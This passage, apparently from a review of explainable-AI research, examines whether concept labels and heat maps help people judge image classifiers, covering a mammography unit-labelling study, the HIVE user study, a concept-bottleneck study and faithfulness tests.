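Wu and colleagues say that "many" units matched known medical signs, but they don't give a number. Their table shows ten selected examples, nine of which have a BI-RADS category. The matches include calcium deposits, masses with spiky edges and distorted tissue. The tenth unit responded to the chest muscle. Because these examples were selected, they don't show what share of all 134 units matched. Some of the other units had no clear connection with cancer, and some responded to mixtures of signs, such as masses and calcium deposits.

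The choice of units also makes it hard to estimate how common the matches are. The team selected some units because their strongest patches mostly showed cancer and added others at random. The three experts were among the paper's authors, so they were not independent judges.

The study by Wu and colleagues supports the claim that some units respond to signs radiologists use. It does not establish their stronger conclusion, that the networks use many of these signs, because they did not switch off the units to see whether the diagnosis changed. They also did not test whether the unit labels helped radiologists make better diagnoses, or catch more of the networks' errors than a heat map would.

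The result is still useful because it gives doctors specific claims to test. If a unit responds to spiky edges, researchers can remove it and measure whether the network misses more cancers with spiky edges. They could then test whether showing the unit's response helps radiologists notice those misses.

### Does a name make a wrong explanation more convincing?

A named concept may persuade people more than a heat map, whether or not the explanation is correct. If "snow" is given as the reason a network labeled a picture a ski slope, viewers can see the snow and may accept the explanation even if the network relied on something else.

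HIVE can't settle this, because its explanations contained no concept names. Its participants believed two thirds of the wrong bird predictions that came with Grad-CAM maps, so people can be too trusting without those names. To choose a model without explanations over one with them, participants wanted it to be, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

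Some evidence suggests that people don't accept concept names blindly. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined cases in which the model's final answer was right but some of its detected concepts were wrong. In one form of the system, each additional wrong concept lowered the odds that participants answered correctly by 28%. In another form, wrong concepts had almost no effect. The analysis was exploratory, and no case had more than two wrong concepts. The reference labels for the bird pictures described the species rather than the individual photograph, so some of the concepts counted as wrong may have been correct.

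If the effect is real, wrong names can make people reject a correct answer. But people can only compare a name with what they see, so they can catch a false claim about what the picture contains more easily than a false claim about what caused the decision. In the topiary-garden example, a viewer can easily object to "sheep", but can't tell from the picture whether the network used the hedge.

Faithfulness tests can help with the second kind of error. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues cut pictures into recognisable pieces and adapt MCD to divide the class score among the resulting concepts. They also add and remove concepts to check whether the ones ranked as important affect the prediction. If removing the hedge concept did not change the prediction, a developer would have reason to distrust an explanation based on hedges,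 even if it looked sensible.

A faithful explanation can still make a wrong answer look right. BagNet's heat maps and ProtoPNet's similarities are part of how those networks compute their answers, yet participants believed more than half of the networks' wrong predictions. A network that mistakes one woodpecker for another may really have relied on the red head, and a person who doesn't know the species will find that reason convincing. Researchers therefore need to test whether people reject wrong answers, as well as whether explanations are faithful.
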